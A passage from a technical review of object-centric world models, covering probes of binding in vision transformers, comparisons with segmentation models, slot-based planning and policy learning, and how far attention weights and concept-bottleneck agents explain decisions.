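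The difference matters to someone who wants to edit one object. Suppose they conclude from the classifier that neuron 1 is "the red neuron" and raise it from 5 to 8 to move red one cell. The state is now (8, 7), and solving the two equations puts red at 2.125 and blue at 1.625, so red has moved too far and blue has moved backwards. If the blocks are close together, blue's movement could change the model's prediction, and they would wrongly attribute that change to red.

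The classifier's weights don't give the right edit either. Here the classifier effectively subtracts the size of the change in neuron 2 from the size of the change in neuron 1, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the state would move red half a cell forward and blue half a cell back. The weights don't indicate which direction to change each neuron, because the classifier ignores the sign of each change.

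To move only red, the person has to add (3, 1). They can find this direction by encoding two images that differ only in red's position and subtracting one latent state from the other. But in a trained network, the right direction may depend on where the blocks already are, so one that works in one scene can fail in another.

Saanum and colleagues found that CWM's codes overlap in this way and suggest that the overlap is useful. In the example, the changes (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so moving either block one cell right changes the code in a similar way. In the disjoint code, the similarity is 0. In the trained models, changes caused by the same action on different objects were almost as similar as changes to the same object in CWM, but much less similar in C-SWM. A network with overlapping codes might therefore apply what it learns from moving the red block to moving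 the blue block.

This is still a hypothesis, and the comparison understates how much a slot model shares between objects. Moving the red object and moving the blue one change different slots, so the two changes have low similarity across the whole latent state. But C-SWM uses the same weights for every slot, so it can apply what it learns about the red object to the blue one without mixing their representations.

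Training might also make the code less mixed without adding slots. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each variable behind an environment as a separate coordinate, and its theory leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. Its editing tests find the coordinate to change by comparing the starting state with the goal. Someone without such a comparison would still have to find out which coordinate represented red's column.

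### A same-object signal in vision transformers

Vision transformers trained on photographs provide evidence from much more varied images. These networks, such as DINO and DINOv2, divide an image into small square patches and compute a vector for each one. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors of two patches show whether the patches belong to the same object, a property they call IsSameObject.

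Their most successful probe computes

σ(*x*ᵀW*y* + *b*),

where *x* and *y* are the two patch vectors, W and *b* are learned, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The probe is called quadratic because it multiplies features of one patch by features of the other. A linear probe, which gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers, can't do this job well. If red patches get one number and blue patches another, the total for a mixed pair is exactly halfway between the totals for two red patches and two blue ones. The probe therefore can't give both matching pairs a higher score than the mixed pair. Multiplication solves the problem. If red patches have the value 1 and blue patches −1, matching pairs give 1 and mixed pairs give −1.

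The researchers trained the probe on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "different" | 72.6% |
| MAE | 76.3% |
| CLIP | 82.9% |
| Network trained on labelled images | 84.2% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% |

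As with CWM, the training task made a large difference. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, while DINOv2 learns to produce similar representations of different views of it. MAE's result is even weaker than it looks, because a threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings reached 77.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the signal. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they took the part of each patch's vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline individual objects, and its overlap score fell from 35.1 to 28.2. The error on DINO's training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced that part of each vector with the correct average for each object, the overlap score rose to 37.0.

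This suggests that the signal is useful, but Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that binding improves performance. Their method assumes that the probe cleanly separates binding from other features. If it doesn't, shuffling also scrambles other information, such as colour or texture. Shuffling an unrelated part of the representation of the same size would show how much of the drop in performance was due to binding.

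The signal also changes from layer to layer. In a test image with several red cars, including two identical ones, the middle layers distinguished individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. Only position can distinguish identical patches, and it became harder to read in the later layers. Whether a world model can distinguish two identical blocks may therefore depend on which layer its features come from.

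### How the signal weakens with distance

The 90.2% is an average over many pairs of patches, and it hides large differences between them. In October 2026, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, reported that the signal weakens as patches of the same object get further apart. Singal, an independent researcher, trained similar probes on balanced sets of pairs and fitted the chance of linking two patches of one object with

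P = *a* exp(−*d*/λ) + *c*,

where *d* is the distance in patches, λ here sets how quickly the signal fades, and *c* is the floor it falls to.

For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of labelled photographs, the probe linked the nearest patches with a probability of 0.69 and those more than 15 patches apart with 0.44. The fitted λ was about 5.5, so only about 7% of the distance-dependent part remained at 15 patches. CLIP showed a similar decline, and MAE had almost no signal to begin with. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe but varied in size between them.

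The probe was least accurate on large objects because they contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. It correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects that covered 64 or more. When Singal compared objects of similar size, the probe was no less accurate on partly hidden objects.

The probe also confuses objects of the same class. Its accuracy on pairs from two different objects was 12 to 13 points lower when the objects were of the same class. The gap was about 5 to 6 points for a simpler method that only measured the similarity of the patch features.

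Singal points out that some decline with distance is close to expected, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar features. The confusion between objects of the same class is more informative, because feature similarity accounts for less than half of it. The cause of the decline is still unknown.

To someone inspecting a model, these errors look like the failures of slots. A long table might appear as several weakly connected pieces, and two similar cups as one object. Ordinary networks learn something about which features belong together, but the probe doesn't recover a complete and reliable list of objects from them.

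### Segmentation models as an alternative

Segmentation models, which outline objects directly, also challenge slots. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models have largely achieved the original goal of isolating objects. The paper compares slot models with two segmentation models, HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation) and SAM (Segment Anything), on still images. The table lists FG-ARI, which measures separation, before mBO, which measures fit.

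| | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 / 43.6 | 67.6 / 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.1 / 24.2 |
| DINOSAUR, fine-tuned | 73.3 / 44.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 / 65.4 | 87.2 / 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 / 73.5 | 84.7 / 69.7 |

The segmentation models did better on both scores, though they hadn't been trained on these data sets. The comparison is a little unfair as a test of learning methods, because HQES and SAM learned from images with masks, while slot models have to discover objects without them. But Rubinstein and colleagues question why researchers should insist on learning without masks when good masks are available, and an engineer who only wants to find the objects has little reason to do so.

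They also tested whether the masks improve image classification. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each object and places it on a grey background before classifying it. In the Waterbirds test, the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 83.6% without masks, 92.1% with masks from a slot model and 96.0% with masks from HQES.

Finding the objects was easier than identifying the relevant one. The results above relied on the correct label to choose the right object, and a real system wouldn't have that label. When the method chose the object automatically, accuracy with HQES masks was 86.8%. On another test, automatic selection reached 88.6%, compared with 91.9% without masks.

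Defenders of slots mainly reply that a mask doesn't give an agent enough information to predict what happens next. For example, if an image shows a red block touching a blue one, their masks don't show whether the red block has just arrived at speed and will set the blue one moving, or whether both are at rest. A world model also has to follow each object from frame to frame and remember it while it is hidden. Rubinstein and colleagues tested only still images, so their results provide little evidence about any of this. For world models, Nazirjonov and colleagues consider keeping each slot on the same object over time more important than segmenting each frame well.

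OCCAM produces a vector for each object as well as a mask. But it crops each object and enlarges the crop to full size, which discards the object's position. A world model would have to restore the position and add the velocity.

The reply doesn't show that slots have to find the objects. A segmentation model could supply the masks, and another part of the system could turn them into states. *Learning to Reason with Persistent Object States for Video Instance Segmentation* (2026) does something like this. It takes candidates from a frozen segmentation model and keeps a lasting state for each object. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) also takes masks as given and treats learning the objects' representations as a separate problem.

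Masks can make up much of the state that an object-centric world model predicts. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) keeps each slot's description fixed and predicts only how its mask will change. *MOSH-WM* (2026) uses slot masks to build a state for each object from quantities that act like position and momentum. Better masks could therefore improve object-centric world models rather than replace them. They might help in experiments like FORCE, where slots located objects too imprecisely for the model to estimate their velocities well.

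### What slots still offer an inspector

If ordinary networks learn about objects anyway, the main advantage of slots is that a person knows where to look for information about each object. The mask of slot 3 shows which object the slot describes, and everything the model has stored about that object should be in the slot's vector. With CWM, a person first has to collect pairs of images in which one object changes and label that object, and with a vision transformer they need labelled masks to train the IsSameObject probe. A model with slots produces the masks itself, so matching a slot to its object needs no labels, although interpreting the slot's vector may still require some.

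*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) tested probes on FloWM, a world model that stores its memory of moving blocks in a grid of learned features. A small probe that took one cell at a time as input found 66% of the blocks outside the camera's view, while a much larger probe that took the whole grid found 89%. The larger probe used about 7 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself. It evidently did part of the computation needed to locate the blocks, so its score doesn't show how directly FloWM's memory stores their positions.

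McMillen and Yilmaz compared this with a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as plain numbers. The tracker found 91% of the hidden blocks, and its records could be read without a probe. However, the simulator gave it the blocks' masks and nearly exact positions, and also identified the blocks during readout. The experiment shows that a separate record for each object is convenient, but a model that learns from images would still have to create those records.

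Slots also make it easier to edit a single object, if each slot matches one object. *Slot-JEPA* warns that its slots aren't guaranteed to be physical objects, and the same is true of other slots learned without labels.

The advantage of not needing labels may also be smaller than it seems. Saanum and colleagues froze CWM's encoder after training it on the cubes, then trained a decoder with slots to reconstruct the images from the encoder's single vector. Without any labels, the decoder learned to draw the cubes one at a time. A person could therefore add slots to a trained model to interpret it. But editing one of the decoder's slots would change only the reconstructed image. To change the model's prediction, the person would still have to work out which of the vector's 50 numbers to alter, and by how much.

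## Planning and learning to act with slots

An agent can use a world model in two main ways. It can search, using the model to compare possible actions at each decision, or it can train a policy in advance on rollouts from the model and then act using the policy alone. Both methods work with slots. Slot-based agents have done best on tasks that require comparing several objects, but they often do no better than scene-centric agents when a robot has to grasp or push something.

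### Searching for a plan

In model predictive control, the agent encodes an image of the goal as well as the current image. It predicts where many sequences of actions would lead and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. It carries out some or all of those actions, looks again and makes a new plan. With K slots, the cost of a plan is typically

J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖*ẑ*ₖ − *g*ₖ‖²,

where *ẑ*ₖ is slot *k* at the end of the rollout and *g*ₖ is the same slot in the goal image.

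Suppose the red block is at (1, 2), the blue block is next to it at (2, 2), and the agent has to move red to (3, 2) and leave blue where it is. The table compares three plans for red under two world models, only one of which has learned that blocks obstruct each other's movement.

| Plan | End with blocking | Cost | End without blocking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up, down | (1, 2) | 2 | (3, 2) | 0 |
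| Up, right, right, down | (3, 2) | 0 | (3, 2) | 0 |
| Up, right, right, right | (4, 3) | 1 | (4, 3) | 1 |

The model without blocking gives the first two plans the same cost, so the agent may choose the one that fails. A person could find the mistake in the predicted slots, which put red in blue's cell after one step. They could also check which slot added most to the cost of each rejected plan, which they couldn't do for an agent that only runs a policy, because it has no rejected plans.

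The cost formula assumes that slot *k* describes the same object in both images. Suppose the model predicts red at (1, 3) in slot 1 and blue at (2, 2) in slot 2, and the goal image shows the same arrangement with the slots swapped. The cost is then 2, even though the plan reaches the goal exactly. Planners that use less stable slots therefore first match the predicted slots to the goal slots with the Hungarian algorithm. This works only if the slots contain more than positions, because otherwise the cost would also be 0 if red and blue had traded places.

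Most planners search by sampling. The cross-entropy method draws random action sequences, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to those and repeats. Nazirjonov and colleagues used 300 sequences per round, 30 rounds and five predictions per sequence, or 45,000 predictions for one plan. Each prediction takes less compute when the latent state is small.

*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses gradients to reduce sampling. Suppose an action *a* moves a block from 0 to *a*, and the goal is at 3. The cost is (*a* − 3)², and at *a* = 1 its slope is −4. Subtracting a quarter of the slope changes *a* to 2, which lowers the cost from 4 to 1. Slot-MPC calculates such slopes by differentiating through the whole slot rollout. Its slots come from SAVi, trained without object labels, and its latent state is 99% smaller than DINO-WM's.

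Spieler and colleagues report better performance and more efficient planning with object-centric models than with scene-centric ones on simulated robot tasks. Planning with gradients also worked better than planning by sampling when the training data covered few of the possible states and actions. But the planner starts from actions proposed by a policy that imitates expert demonstrations, so some of its success may come from the experts.

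### Slot quality and planning success

In August 2026, Nazirjonov and colleagues published a controlled study of whether slots that match objects better also lead to better plans. They trained a separate world model on slots from each of different stages of SlotContrast's training, keeping the architecture and planner the same. They tested the models on PushT, the task with the T-shaped block. An attempt succeeds if the combined position error of agent and block is below 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20° of the goal. Random actions succeed 2% of the time.

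Planning success correlated at 0.96 with video FG-ARI (object separation) and at 0.94 with mBO (mask fit). Once the slots were good, further improvements made little difference. However, all the slots came from one encoder at different stages of training, so anything else that improved during training, such as how precisely the slots record positions, would correlate with success too.

The study also tested two additions that C-JEPA had relied on: hiding some slots during training, and proprioception (the agent's readings of its own body position). The table gives success on PushT.

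| | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast with proprioception | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR with proprioception | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

With VideoSAUR's weaker slots, the model needed both additions to reach 85.3%, while with SlotContrast's slots it reached 84.7% without either. Each figure averages three runs of 50 goals, so the difference is one attempt in 150. Hiding slots helped only when the slots were weak and the model also received proprioception. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model used proprioception as a shortcut and learned little from it about how objects interact. This could also explain why hiding an object helped in C-JEPA's own experiments.

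Without additions, VideoSAUR produced slots that matched the objects poorly, yet the agent still succeeded in three out of four attempts. Successful planning therefore doesn't prove that people can interpret the slots.

The relation between slot quality and success was weaker on OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube, and it levelled off early. FG-ARI and mBO depend mostly on the large arm there, not the small cube. The task is also a poor test of planning, because random actions succeed 48% of the time. An attempt counts as a success if the cube ends within 4 cm of its target, wherever the arm is. The collapsed version of LeWM described earlier also scored 48%, so it probably planned no better than chance.

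### Changing colours, sizes and shapes

Nazirjonov and colleagues then compared their slot model with two scene-centric models, DINO-WM and LeWM, changing one feature of the scene at a time without retraining any of the models.

When objects on PushT changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour lowered the success of all three, LeWM's most. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM performed close to normally under every change. LeWM performed fairly well when the cube or arm changed, but a new background colour or camera angle reduced its performance to close to the level of random actions.

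Pretraining is the most likely reason for the difference. The slot model and DINO-WM both start from features learned from a large and varied set of images, while LeWM had seen only one version of each scene. Comparing the slot model with DINO-WM is a fairer test of slots, and the slot model's advantage there was much smaller. This test is still imperfect, because the slot model used newer DINOv3 features and DINO-WM used DINOv2.

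Every model failed when the shape of an object changed. A square block moves differently from a T-shaped one when pushed, so recognising the object isn't enough. Slots didn't give the model a general representation of contact that it could apply to a new shape.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024), in *SOLD*, train a policy on rollouts of slots. The method follows the Dreamer agents.

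1. SAVi learns slots from videos of random actions, without object labels.
2. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happens. The world model learns from these records to predict the next slots and the reward.
3. Starting from stored frames, the world model produces rollouts of 15 steps in which the policy chooses the actions.
4. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow each predicted state.
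5. Training adjusts the policy to favour actions that lead to higher estimated returns.

The estimated return at step *t* is

R(t) = *r*(t+1) + γ[(1 − λ)*v*(t+1) + λR(t+1)],

where *r* is the predicted reward and *v* is the critic's estimate. The constant γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ sets how far to rely on the rest of the rollout instead of the critic. At the end of the rollout, R equals *v*.

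Suppose a two-step rollout with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 has predicted rewards of 0 and 1, and the critic's estimates are 2 and 3. The return after the first step is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the return from the start is 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3.7), or about 2.57. The rewards and the critic's estimates are all predictions, so if a slot moves wrongly during the rollout, the policy can learn from a return that it would never get in the real environment.

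When the agent acts, the policy reads the current and earlier slots but doesn't run new rollouts. A person who finds an accurate rollout therefore can't assume it influenced the decision.

Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD on simulated robot-arm tasks with several coloured objects. In some tasks, the target is red, or the reddest object. In the others, the target is the odd one out, so the agent has to compare the objects. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

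| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red target | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
| Reach the reddest target | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 | 91.1 |
| Push the red block | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Pick up the red block | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| Reach the odd one out | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Reach the odd one out among groups | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 69.6 |
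| Push the odd one out | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
| Pick up the odd one out | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |

SOLD did far better than DreamerV3 at reaching the odd one out, but DreamerV3 was better at pushing and picking up a red block. SOLD's advantage in picking up the odd one out is uncertain, because the standard deviation was 25 points for SOLD and 36 for DreamerV3. The version without slots is a weak control because it did worse than DreamerV3 on every task, so its low scores probably reflect more than the lack of slots.

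SOLD's encoder keeps learning after the initial training. Random actions rarely lift a block, so an encoder trained only on them gets few examples of blocks in the air. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the encoder, lifted blocks dissolved in the reconstructed images.

*SOLD*, published at ICML 2025, also plots the policy's attention to each slot. In one example, the policy attended to the goal marker 15 steps after it was last visible. The paper's plain-language summary describes such plots as making robots more interpretable by showing which objects they attend to when choosing an action. Like other attention plots, these can suggest which slots to test but can't prove that an object changed the action.

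### Good predictions and a poor policy

Ferraro and colleagues also trained a policy on object-centric rollouts, with a less encouraging result. Their model is DLPWM, the particle model described earlier, which learns without labels or a pretrained encoder.

DLPWM reconstructed images better than DreamerV3 did, according to LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Lower scores are better. On a cube-lifting task, DLPWM scored 0.038 and DreamerV3 scored 0.050. On objects with new combinations of shape and colour, they scored 0.064 and 0.096, respectively. Their predictions 15 steps ahead were about equally good.

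The policies did worse than DreamerV3's. Ferraro and colleagues tried two ways of combining the particles for the policy, a graph network and a transformer. With either, the arm learned to reach the cube within 100,000 steps but had trouble grasping and lifting it.

Their explanation is the disturbance described earlier, in which the cube's particle began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it. The timing fits, since the policy struggled at the stage where the particles became unreliable. A small shift in the cube's position could also make the gripper miss while hardly affecting a score for the whole image. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers trained each model only twice and didn't test whether steadier particles would improve grasping. DLPWM also differs from DreamerV3 in other ways that could have affected the results.

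They propose giving the policy a running average of each object's state. For example, the average could keep 90% of its old value and take 10% from the new reading. If the cube is at 10 and a disturbance moves the reading to 14 for one frame, the average rises only to 10.4. The policy would also receive the raw reading, and optionally its latest change, so it could still respond to real movements. If the policy then learned to lift the cube, this would be evidence for the hypothesis.

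### Pointing out the objects in advance

An agent doesn't have to discover objects if a person points them out. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) presents OC-STORM, which takes this approach. A person marks the important objects in typically 6 to 12 frames. Cutie, a frozen segmentation network trained on natural images, then follows the objects and produces a vector for each. The world model predicts these vectors together with a representation of the whole image, so OC-STORM is only partly object-centric. OC-STORM trains its policy on the world model's rollouts.

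They tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 frames of training data per game. The score is

(agent − random) / (human − random),

so 0% is random play and 100% is human level. In Pong, random play scores −21, a person 15 and OC-STORM 21, which gives 42/36, or 117%.

| | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all games | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| Median over all games | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Mean, objects reliably detected | 147.7% | 186.2% |
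| Mean, other games | 80.8% | 83.4% |

OC-STORM scored higher than STORM, the same kind of agent without the object vectors, on 18 of the 26 games. But more than half of the increase in the mean came from Krull, where the score rose from 461% to 760%, and the median hardly changed.

The benefit was much larger in the 13 games where the segmentation network could find all the important objects. How the objects were represented also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues gave the world model Cutie's masks instead of its vectors, the mean fell to 107.2%, below STORM without any object information. Replacing Cutie's vectors with SAM2's also lowered the mean, to 124.6%, even though SAM2 does better on segmentation benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues think SAM2's vectors may lose information about position because SAM2 uses them for classification.

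The researchers expected a larger benefit in Hollow Knight, a newer game with detailed, moving backgrounds. STORM reconstructed the game's background well but left out the player and the boss. OC-STORM learned faster and scored higher than STORM against most bosses, with about three hours of play and three training runs for each boss.

### Tree search over slots

Tree search combines planning with training a policy. The agent builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch is an action and each new node is a state predicted by the world model. A value network estimates how good each new state is, and the search explores the promising branches more often. The policy then learns to choose actions in proportion to

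N(*a*)^(1/T),

where N(*a*) is the number of times the search tried action *a* from the current state and T is a constant. If the search tries one action 30 times and another 20 times, and T is 0.25, the policy learns to choose the first action with a probability of 30⁴ / (30⁴ + 20⁴), or 84%.

Vakhitov and colleagues built ObjectZero, a slot-based agent of this kind, from the code of a scene-centric agent called EfficientZeroV2. They replaced its networks with a slot encoder and graph networks but kept almost all its settings, so comparing the two agents is a fairly direct test of slots. In one of the two tasks, a robot finger has to touch a target without first touching a distractor, and in the other, an arm has to lift a block.

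ObjectZero outperformed earlier object-centric agents on both tasks but only roughly matched EfficientZeroV2. Its encoder had also been pretrained on at least 300,000 images of random play, while EfficientZeroV2 trains its encoder with the rest of the agent. So slots worked with tree search but gave the agent no clear advantage.

COMET, the successor by Vakhitov and colleagues, uses a transformer instead of graph networks and combines the action with each slot separately. It also borrows a mechanism from STICA, another slot-based agent, that gives every slot a relevance score between 0 and 1 to control how much it influences the policy. Vakhitov and colleagues call these "causality scores" but warn that they are learned weights, not measured causal effects. In a shooting game, for example, COMET wrongly gave a high score to part of the background.

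COMET was compared with UniZero, a scene-centric agent, and several object-centric agents on eight tasks. Each agent's score on a task was divided by the best score any agent reached on it, so that scores could be averaged across tasks. COMET had the highest average early in training, but its advantage varied a lot between tasks.

The agent learned faster than the others and reached higher final performance on two tasks that required comparing simple objects. It performed about as well as the others in the shooting game and in a task of pushing one object with another. OCDreamer, another object-centric agent, did better at lifting a block and pushing a cube. Vakhitov and colleagues think this is because the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot.

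ObjectZero and COMET both freeze an encoder trained on random play. Freezing the encoder this way made lifted blocks dissolve in SOLD, so it may also have hurt COMET on the lifting task. For the cube-pushing task, COMET used SlotContrast without its contrastive loss. That loss had greatly improved SlotContrast's scores for separating and tracking objects, but nobody has tested whether it would help on this task.

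### When slots help an agent

These systems didn't all have to find objects from the same information.

| | Object labels | Source of the object representations |
|---|---|---|
| Slot model of Nazirjonov and colleagues | None | SlotContrast with pretrained DINOv3 features |
| Slot-MPC | None | SAVi, trained before the transition model |
| SOLD | None | SAVi, trained on random play and then updated |
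| DLPWM | None | Particles learned from the task's images |
| OC-STORM | Usually 6 to 12 marked frames | Frozen segmentation network |
| ObjectZero | None | Frozen SLATE or DINOSAUR |
| COMET | None | Frozen SLATE, DINOSAUR or SlotContrast |

(SLATE is a slot encoder for simple scenes.)

Slots helped most when the agent had to compare objects to work out which one mattered. SOLD's largest gains were on tasks that required finding the odd one out, and COMET did best on comparison tasks. This fits the binding argument, because a policy can compare slots directly but has to separate the objects first if it is given a single vector. When the agent doesn't need to compare objects, as in ObjectZero's two tasks, a good scene-centric agent can do just as well.

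The object representations also have to be good. OC-STORM gained little where its network missed important objects, and planning on PushT improved as the slots improved. Even accurate masks did little for OC-STORM without informative vectors.

Contact between objects remains difficult for slot-based agents, though some can handle it. SOLD pushed and picked up red blocks more than 80% of the time. It kept updating its encoder during training, which probably helped, but DLPWM also kept learning and still failed to lift the cube reliably. The two experiments used different representations and tasks, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

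### Reading an unstable slot

Suppose the position encoded in a block's slot shifts 2 cm to the left as the arm approaches, and the gripper closes 2 cm to the left of the block. Someone reading the slot would get the block's position wrong but might still explain the mistake correctly if the policy uses the slot, because the policy received the same wrong position. If the slot had given the right position, the fault would more likely lie in the policy. A person needs both the slot and an independent measurement of the block's position to tell these cases apart.

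When slots swap objects, they can mislead a person without harming the agent. A planner that matches slots to the goal before comparing the two doesn't need the red block to stay in slot 3. It can still find a good plan after slot 3 switches to the blue block, but a person following that slot may think it still represents the red one.

Comparing a prediction with the next image doesn't always reveal the source of an error. In COMET's object-pushing task, the predicted slots became inaccurate when the objects came close together, but the encoder's slots for the real images also stopped matching the earlier ones. A difference between the predicted and encoded slots could then come from the transition model, the encoder or both.

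The running average proposed for DLPWM would make the slots steadier but slower to reflect real movement. If the cube moves from 10 to 14 and stays there, the average reaches only about 11.6 after five frames. A person reading only the average would think the cube was still moving long after it had stopped.

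## Explaining an agent's decisions by its objects

Reading a block's position from its slot helps explain an action only if the policy uses that position. Some agents estimate how much each slot should influence the policy, and others choose actions with readable rules about named objects. With any agent, a person can also change one object and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Weighting the slots inside the policy

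STICA, the agent whose relevance scores COMET uses, is designed to focus its policy on the objects that matter. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) train STICA's slots, transition model and policy without labels or pretraining.

STICA encodes each frame as five slots and keeps a separate vector for the static background. A transformer takes the slots, the action and the reward as tokens, compares these vectors with one another, and predicts the next slots. The policy trains on 15-step rollouts from this model.

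The policy is also a transformer. It reads the slots together with an extra token, whose output becomes the action. For each slot *k*, a small network estimates a causality score *p*ₖ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the slot's object matters for the decision. The policy then multiplies its ordinary attention weights by these factors:

- *p*ₖ where the action token takes in information from slot *k*
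- *p*ⱼ*p*ₖ + (1 − *p*ⱼ)(1 − *p*ₖ) where slot *j* takes in information from slot *k*
- 0 where a slot takes in information from the action token

Finally, it rescales the weights for each token to add up to 1.

Suppose the action token puts a weight of 0.2 on itself, 0.4 on a green button the agent must press and 0.4 on a slot that shows only the horizon. If the button's score is 0.9 and the horizon's is 0.1, the products are 0.2, 0.36 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. The factor between the two slots is 0.18, so some information about the horizon can still enter the button's slot in one layer and reach the action in the next.

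Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot with a forward-facing camera drives to goals or presses buttons among obstacles. They also used three tasks with a fixed camera. One baseline, PPO, trains a policy without a world model. TWM is the scene-centric agent they built STICA on.

| | PPO | TWM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
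| Safety Gym, mean return over eight tasks | 3.15 | 8.39 | 10.20 | 3.73 | 12.38 |
| Move to the target object | not given | 72.7% | 67.7% | not given | 73.7% |
| Push an object to a goal | not given | 8.0% | 15.6% | not given | 33.3% |
| Touch a block with a robot finger | not given | 77.2% | 69.7% | 59.0% | 86.7% |

These are averages over three runs. DreamerV3 had a higher return than STICA on one of the simpler Safety Gym tasks, 19.13 compared with 13.63. TD-MPC2 had only 5 million parameters, while STICA had about 35 million. Nishimoto and Matsubara left out two tasks that require comparing objects because they didn't suit causal attention. Slots have helped other agents most on such tasks, but every object matters there, so scores that mark some objects as irrelevant are probably of little use.

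On two of the button tasks, using slots only in the world model gave marginally better results than TWM. Adding causal attention to the policy and to the network that estimates future reward improved performance substantially. So for STICA, how the policy used the slots seems to have mattered more than having them in the world model.

However, Nishimoto and Matsubara use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, and, as in COMET, the causality scores aren't measured causal effects. The pattern of possible links is fixed in advance, and the network estimates only how likely each object is to be relevant. The scores don't describe which objects affect one another in the environment, as an interaction graph would. The paper doesn't compare the scores with true causes or test whether moving a high-scoring object changes the action.

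### Why attention weights can mislead

Nishimoto and Matsubara plotted the attention weights to show which objects STICA uses. The policy's weights were mostly on the target, with some on other objects. Without causal attention, the weights were spread over many objects and sometimes the horizon. But multiplying the weights by the scores is designed to make them more selective, so a plot with weights concentrated on a few objects is weak evidence that the policy relies on the right ones.

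As in a transition model, an object with a large attention weight can have little effect on the agent's decision. Suppose an agent that plays Pong multiplies a signal from each object by that object's attention weight, adds the results, and moves up if the total is positive.

| | Attention weight | Signal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Opponent's paddle | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |

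The total is 0.48, so the agent moves up. An attention plot would make the ball look four times as important as the opponent's paddle, but the paddle contributes five times as much. If the ball's signal changed to −0.1, the total would be 0.32 and the agent would still move up. If the paddle's signal changed to −2, the total would be −0.32 and the agent would move down. (Real attention weights may also change when an object moves.)

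A person can check an attention plot by moving the object with the high weight, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the policy's action probabilities before and after. Moving an object with a low weight by the same distance serves as a control. For example, if the green button moves from the left of STICA's view to the right, the agent should become more likely to turn right. If the action probabilities hardly change over many such moves, the attention on the button doesn't explain the agent's actions.

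### Decisions from named properties

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by building agents whose decision rules a person can read. Their successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots) use named concepts, such as an object's position or the distance between two objects. The researchers build each agent in four steps.

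1. An object extractor lists the objects in recent frames and their properties, such as type, position and size.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations between objects, such as their distance along one axis.
3. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these values.
4. An algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action.

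In a skiing game, for example, one decision tree steered right because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. A person can trust that this comparison contributed to the action because the tree selects actions only through such comparisons.

The relations are important for keeping the trees readable. Removing them noticeably hurt the neural-network version in only one of nine games, but hurt the trees in six. A neural network can calculate a distance from two positions, whereas a simple tree compares one number at a time with a threshold.

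SCoBots, which have no world model, scored about as well as ordinary agents trained on pixels, but their objects came from a tool that reads the game's memory almost perfectly. The results therefore show how well an agent with readable decisions can play when the objects are already known. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less accurate extractor by hiding 5% of detections and adding position errors of about 3 pixels. The neural-network version of SCoBots still learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds SCoBots with object extractors trained without labels.

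### The shortcut in Pong

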